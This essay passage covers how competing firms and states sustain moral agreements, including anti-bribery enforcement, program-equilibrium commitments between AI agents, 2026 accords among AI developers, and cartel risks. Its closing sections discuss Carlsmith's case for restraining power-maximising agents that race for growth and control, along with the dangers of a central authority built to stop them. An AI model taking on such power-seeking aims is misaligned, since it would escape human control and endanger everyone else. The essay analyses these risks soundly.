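Britain signed the convention but did little about it for a decade. Lobbyists and members of the government defeated several attempts to pass a stronger law. In June 2008 the OECD's working group on bribery complained that Britain had not brought a single foreign bribery case to court. Ministers published a draft bill the following March, and Parliament passed it as the Bribery Act 2010. The Act allows unlimited fines. It also covers foreign firms with operations in Britain, which made it harder for lobbyists to argue that it put British firms at a disadvantage.

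Share prices around the publication of the draft bill show what investors expected the Act to cost. Zeume (2017), in *Bribes and Firm Value*, found that British firms operating in highly corrupt countries lost value, while their foreign competitors there gained. In an earlier draft (Zeume 2016), which covered 1,097 British firms and 9,457 others, British firms one standard deviation more exposed to corrupt countries than average lost 0.7 per cent of their value, or about $12.9 million each. A firm with seven subsidiaries in Britain would increase its exposure by about one standard deviation if it moved one of them to Russia.

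Foreign firms that competed directly with British firms outside the OECD gained 0.5 per cent, and the competitors based outside the OECD gained almost twice as much. Over the following years, British firms opened fewer subsidiaries in these markets, and their sales there grew 12 percentage points more slowly than foreign firms' sales.

Some of the loss could reflect legal bills and fear of prosecution, even at firms that had never paid a bribe. Zeume responds that sales also slowed at subsidiaries that stayed open, especially in the most corrupt countries. This suggests that firms were losing contracts, although nervous firms might also have turned down honest work that looked risky.

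Even so, a fall of 0.7 per cent is smaller than the movement in many share prices in an ordinary week. If a British firm made a tenth of its sales in the affected markets, a gap of 12 percentage points there would lower its total growth by 1.2 points. Most firms could afford that. A construction company that depended on government contracts in corrupt countries would suffer much more.

### Bribes that moved to other firms

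China and India have not joined the convention, so their companies can compete for the same contracts without facing its rules at home. Suppose five companies bid for a contract that would earn the winner $10 million, and each pays a bribe to get an equal chance of winning. The bribe is worth up to $2 million to each company. If the convention stops three of them from bribing and they drop out, the other two each have an even chance, and the bribe is worth up to $5 million to each. Better compliance by members therefore gives companies from non-member countries more reason to bribe.

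Chapman, Jensen and colleagues (2021), in *“Leakage” in international regulatory regimes*, formally modelled this effect and found signs of it in Vietnam. Firms from member countries shifted towards paying bribes through intermediaries, such as local subcontractors. Earlier research in Vietnam had found that, after 2010, bribery fell among foreign firms from member countries and rose among those from other countries.

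Crippa and his colleagues tested whether the same thing happened worldwide. They collected 1,445 alleged cases of cross-border bribery between 2000 and 2019, then kept the 658 that first came to light outside the bribing firm's home country. Otherwise, firms whose own governments prosecuted them energetically would have looked unusually corrupt.

Where firms from the convention's member countries faced little competition from outside firms, stricter enforcement reduced their bribery by an amount about equal to its earlier average. Where competition was fiercest, outside firms added nearly two cases of bribery for every one that members' firms gave up, so the convention increased total bribery there.

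These figures are rough because most bribes never come to light. If members' firms learned to hide their bribes behind subcontractors, as Chapman and colleagues found in Vietnam, some of the apparent compliance is concealed bribery. The worst result also applies only at the highest levels of competition, so it does not show that the convention failed overall. In a business survey reported by Corporate Compliance Insights, the share of American companies that said they had lost out to corrupt competitors fell from 44 per cent in 2006 to 24 per cent in 2015, which is weak evidence against such a failure.

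A second weakness is that penalties are often too low. A study of 166 prosecuted cases, cited by Zeume, found that a $1 bribe brought in contracts worth $11 on average. At a profit margin of 20 per cent, the firm gains $1.20 after paying the bribe. If it has a one-in-ten chance of being caught, only a penalty above $12 for each dollar of bribes would deter it. Another study, of 143 American enforcement actions, found that prosecution cost firms more than the contracts were worth only when prosecutors also charged them with financial fraud.

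The Duke Center for International Development concludes that such agreements should include as many relevant parties as possible and have strong enforcement from the start. The United States partly made up for missing members by prosecuting foreign companies. In Crippa's data, 351 cases came to light outside both the firm's home country and the country where it paid the bribe, and the United States brought roughly two-thirds of them.

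### The pause of February 2025

On 10 February 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department to open no new foreign bribery cases for 180 days unless the attorney general made an exception. *Pausing Foreign Corrupt Practices Act Enforcement* (2025), the order published in the Federal Register, says that excessive enforcement "actively harms American economic competitiveness" and therefore national security. It mentions critical minerals and deep-water ports as areas where American companies need an advantage. Firms had made much the same complaint in the 1980s, but Congress responded by trying to bind their foreign rivals too.

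IBA Global Insight's *Trump’s ‘America First’ stamp on foreign bribery enforcement* reports that the pause ended in June, when the department published new guidelines. Prosecutors now give priority to bribery that involves drug cartels, threatens national security or harms identifiable American companies, as well as to serious misconduct such as large bribes. Morrison Foerster's *Top 10 International Anti-Corruption Developments for June 2025* (2025) points out that the department had not generally considered America's economic interests when deciding whether to open a case. Article 5 of the convention forbids members to let national economic interest influence such decisions.

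Other members had few ways to respond. According to the OECD's (2025) summary of the working group's March meeting, the United States gave an oral update on the order. At the same meeting, the group expressed regret that Denmark was late with two reports and invited its ambassador to the next session. Such embarrassment may work on a government that wants a reputation for fighting corruption, but it is a weak threat against one that thinks the rule is a mistake.

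McBride reports in *The State Of FCPA Enforcement* that by July 2026 the Justice Department's website listed only one corporate enforcement action dated that year. That action was against Scoular, an American company that had used customs brokers to pay Mexican officials more than $400,000 to overlook problems with its shipments. The bribes saved Scoular over $6.5 million, and it agreed to pay just over $10 million in penalties. On those sums alone, such bribes would be profitable unless the chance of being caught exceeded about 60 per cent.

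Enforcement has continued, however. Morrison Foerster's *Top 10 International Anti-Corruption Developments for October 2026* (2026) reports that a former aircraft maintenance manager pleaded guilty in the United States that month, and that Australia and Brazil resolved long-running foreign bribery cases. In November, American prosecutors announced their first case under a 2023 law against bribe-taking by foreign officials, according to WilmerHale's *DOJ Announces First Enforcement Of The Foreign Extortion Prevention Act* (2026). Mondaq's *Global Anti-Corruption Insights* (2026) notes that the European Union also adopted an anti-corruption directive.

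The 1977 law is also still in force. Prosecutors generally have five years to bring a bribery charge, so a firm that paid a bribe in 2026 could face charges under the next president. This gives cautious firms a reason to keep their compliance departments. The agreement has survived so far, but with much less help from the United States, which did the most to create it.

### What AI could add

AI could make inspection cheaper by comparing payrolls, electricity bills and delivery records from thousands of workshops. This matters most when offenders cannot pay large fines. If a workshop has £40,000 and inspectors catch one offender in four, the expected fine can never exceed £10,000, which is less than the £15,000 gain from cheating. If software raised the detection rate to three in four, the expected fine could reach £30,000, which could deter even an owner with no scruples.

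AI agents might also make promises that others could check in advance. In *Program Equilibrium* (2004), the computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz studied games in which each player submits a computer program that can read the other player's program before acting. Suppose both shirt-makers leave hiring to programs, and each submits one that employs adults if the other program is identical to it and children otherwise.

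Suppose two workshop owners each submit a program that employs adults if the other owner's program is identical and children otherwise. Both workshops then employ adults, and each owner gets £50,000. If one owner submits a different program, the other's program employs children, and the owner who deviated gets £35,000 by employing children or £30,000 by employing adults. Neither owner can gain by changing programs, even if they meet only once and no court would enforce their agreement.

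The instruction is fragile, because a single extra space would make two programs differ. In *Robust Program Equilibrium* (2019), Caspar Oesterheld proposed a more tolerant version. The program employs adults immediately in, say, 5 per cent of cases. Otherwise it simulates how the other program would respond to it and copies that response. If both owners use it, each simulation may start another, but the chain eventually reaches one that employs adults, and both workshops then do so. A rival that always employs children gets £65,000 in 5 per cent of cases and £35,000 in the rest, an average of £36,500, so cheating still does not pay.

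Unlike these players, real firms can keep some of the relevant conduct outside the program's control. For example, an owner could let the program hire adults for her workshop while her brother employs children in another building. A rival also needs proof that the program it inspected is the one in use. With today's language models, even a complete copy would not be enough, because nobody can reliably predict from a model's weights how it will behave in every situation.

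Inspection also reveals secrets. A competitor could learn a great deal from a program that sets wages and prices, so firms might need a trusted third party to examine both firms' programs. The problem is worse for states. An army that let an enemy read its software would show the enemy where to attack, and the army could still be hiding a second system. The method is therefore most promising for narrow, fully digital dealings, such as an agreement between two purchasing agents not to lie to each other.

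Coordination also depends on both players preferring the agreement. An owner who does not mind employing children earns £50,000 whether both workshops employ adults or both employ children, so he gains nothing by submitting a cooperative program.

### Joint restraint among AI developers in 2026

AI developers and governments tried several forms of coordination in 2026. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September, Amodei proposed outside evaluators working inside AI companies, industry coordination on the pace of progress, and global cooperation. Anthropic committed to hosting evaluators whatever others did. Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would match this, according to the news agency ANI.

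Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed an accord with Trump at the White House on 29 September. It covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee. The accord is voluntary and has no legal force, though Trump called it morally binding. On 25 September, after a summit between Trump and Xi Jinping, the United States announced a channel for reporting AI incidents to China and a continuing dialogue, with the next exchange due by November.

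| | Can others observe conduct? | Penalty for breaking the agreement | Who is outside it? | Control of entry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluators at Anthropic and OpenAI | Yes, if evaluators get enough access | Damage to reputation | Developers that made no such pledge | None |
| White House accord | Partly, through auditors | Damage to reputation | All but six companies | None |
| US–China dialogue | Only incidents that a government reports | None announced | All other states | None |

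All three arrangements deal mainly with information. Evaluators could report whether a company was keeping to a limit, but the matching pledge did not limit how fast either company would develop its models. These arrangements could be a first step, since the anti-bribery convention also began with modest enforcement and became stricter after 2010. But the convention's members had agreed from the start on what they were forbidding.

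Support for a limit was also uneven. Mark Zuckerberg, who runs Meta, implied in September that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary, and Trump said the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes". A pact between only Anthropic and OpenAI would leave out Google, Meta, xAI and every Chinese developer. Any of these might overtake them during a long pause.

Controlling entry should be easier in advanced AI than in shirt-making. Training a leading model takes huge data centres and specialised chips from a handful of suppliers, and governments can already restrict exports of those chips. An agreement could penalise developers that refused inspections by denying them chips. It would need the American and Chinese governments to cooperate, and it would weaken if developers learned to train dangerous models with much less computing power.

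### When an agreement becomes a cartel

Competition authorities are suspicious of agreements between rivals, for good reason. If the two shirt-makers agree to employ adults, the price rises from £9.50 to £10, and the extra 50p pays for adult labour. But once they are discussing costs, they could also agree to charge £10.50, and each would then earn £100,000 instead of £50,000. The programs that can enforce a promise about child labour could enforce a price just as well. Controlling who can enter the market helps to protect a moral rule, but it also protects a cartel from newcomers who would undercut it.

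Profits can help distinguish a genuine moral agreement from a self-serving one. A rule that raises costs and leaves margins unchanged is probably genuine. This test is harder to apply to an agreement among leading AI developers to slow down, because a delay saves them money on research and protects their existing products from newer ones.

Competition law can obstruct a moral agreement between firms. Dutch supermarkets and poultry producers planned to stop selling the cheapest chicken and replace it with meat from birds kept in somewhat better conditions. In 2015 the Dutch competition authority objected. It estimated that the change would cost €1.46 a kilo, while shoppers valued the improvement at only 82 cents. The authority counted the chickens' welfare only to the extent that shoppers would pay for it.

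Later events support the authority's view, however. In 2020 it reported that supermarkets acting separately had exceeded the standard they had planned to adopt together. Campaigners and competition for customers seem to have raised standards without the agreement.

### Common rules can protect a bad morality

A rule that binds every firm protects the moral view of whoever wrote it. A law that requires every employer to discriminate, for example, removes the penalty that Becker expected competition to impose on prejudice. Jennifer Roback's *The Political Economy of Segregation* (1986) describes how cities in the American South forced streetcar companies to separate black and white passengers around 1900. Many companies had resisted because running extra cars and policing the seats cost money. Once the law applied to every company, none could win passengers or save money by ignoring it.

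Competition lets firms try different standards, some of which will be better than the common one. Legislators have to reconsider a rule that has an expiry date, but the expiry date also gives firms that profit from lower standards a regular chance to get rid of the rule. Rules against clear and lasting wrongs, such as child labour, can reasonably be harder to repeal than rules about a technology that nobody yet understands well.

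### Competition or control

Actors that want the race to continue, such as power-maximisers, are the hardest case, because others have to stop them by force or prevent them from arising. Britain could use force against Portuguese and Brazilian slave traders because its navy was far stronger than Portugal's or Brazil's. Using force against an equal might start the kind of contest that a common rule is supposed to prevent.

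Carlsmith is fairly optimistic about stopping races that every participant would like to end, since all would gain from a deal. He thinks stopping power-maximisers calls for more alarming measures. Authorities might have to forbid anyone to create agents with such values, or limit reproduction, military power, technical progress and the settlement of space. He compares this to the myth of Cronus, who ate his children because of a prophecy that one of them would overthrow him.

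Such an authority might fail to protect moral commitments, because it would have to foresee new kinds of competitor and stop its own officials and factions from competing for power in the same way. Even if it succeeded, it could do terrible harm by becoming a tyranny or by ending the experiments through which people learn what is good. Carlsmith warns that supporters of central control tend to picture the version they would choose, and may get a different one. A civilisation that had restrained itself could also lose to an unrestrained one from elsewhere.

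Carlsmith concludes that the best futures probably require a good deal of restraint, at least on power-maximisers, because he thinks it plausible enough that a world of unrestrained competition would be very bad. He also takes seriously the possibility that it would be less bleak than critics expect, since power-maximisers would still have to be intelligent enough to build spaceships, and they might be conscious and varied. When an audience member remarked that such restraint sounded like the limits liberal democracies place on markets, he agreed that his first answer was a mixture of freedom and control.

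How much control is worth the risk depends on how likely the authority is to be honest and competent. Suppose the best future is worth 100 and unrestrained competition leads to one worth 40. A powerful central authority leads to a future worth 90 if it is good and 10 if it is bad. A narrower authority, which can only stop power-maximisers, leads to one worth 70 if it is good and 35 if it is bad. The powerful authority is better than unrestrained competition if its chance of being good is above 38 per cent, and the narrower one is better if its chance is above 14 per cent. If both have the same chance of being good, the powerful authority is better than the narrower one only if that chance is above 56 per cent.

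The numbers are invented, but they illustrate why someone who distrusts governments might still accept a few strict limits. Those limits have to be narrow enough that a bad government can do little harm with them, but strong enough to stop an actor that puts all its resources into growth. Ordinary competitors could gradually become power-maximisers, so an authority confined to stopping power-maximisers would have to decide when an ambitious company or state had become one.
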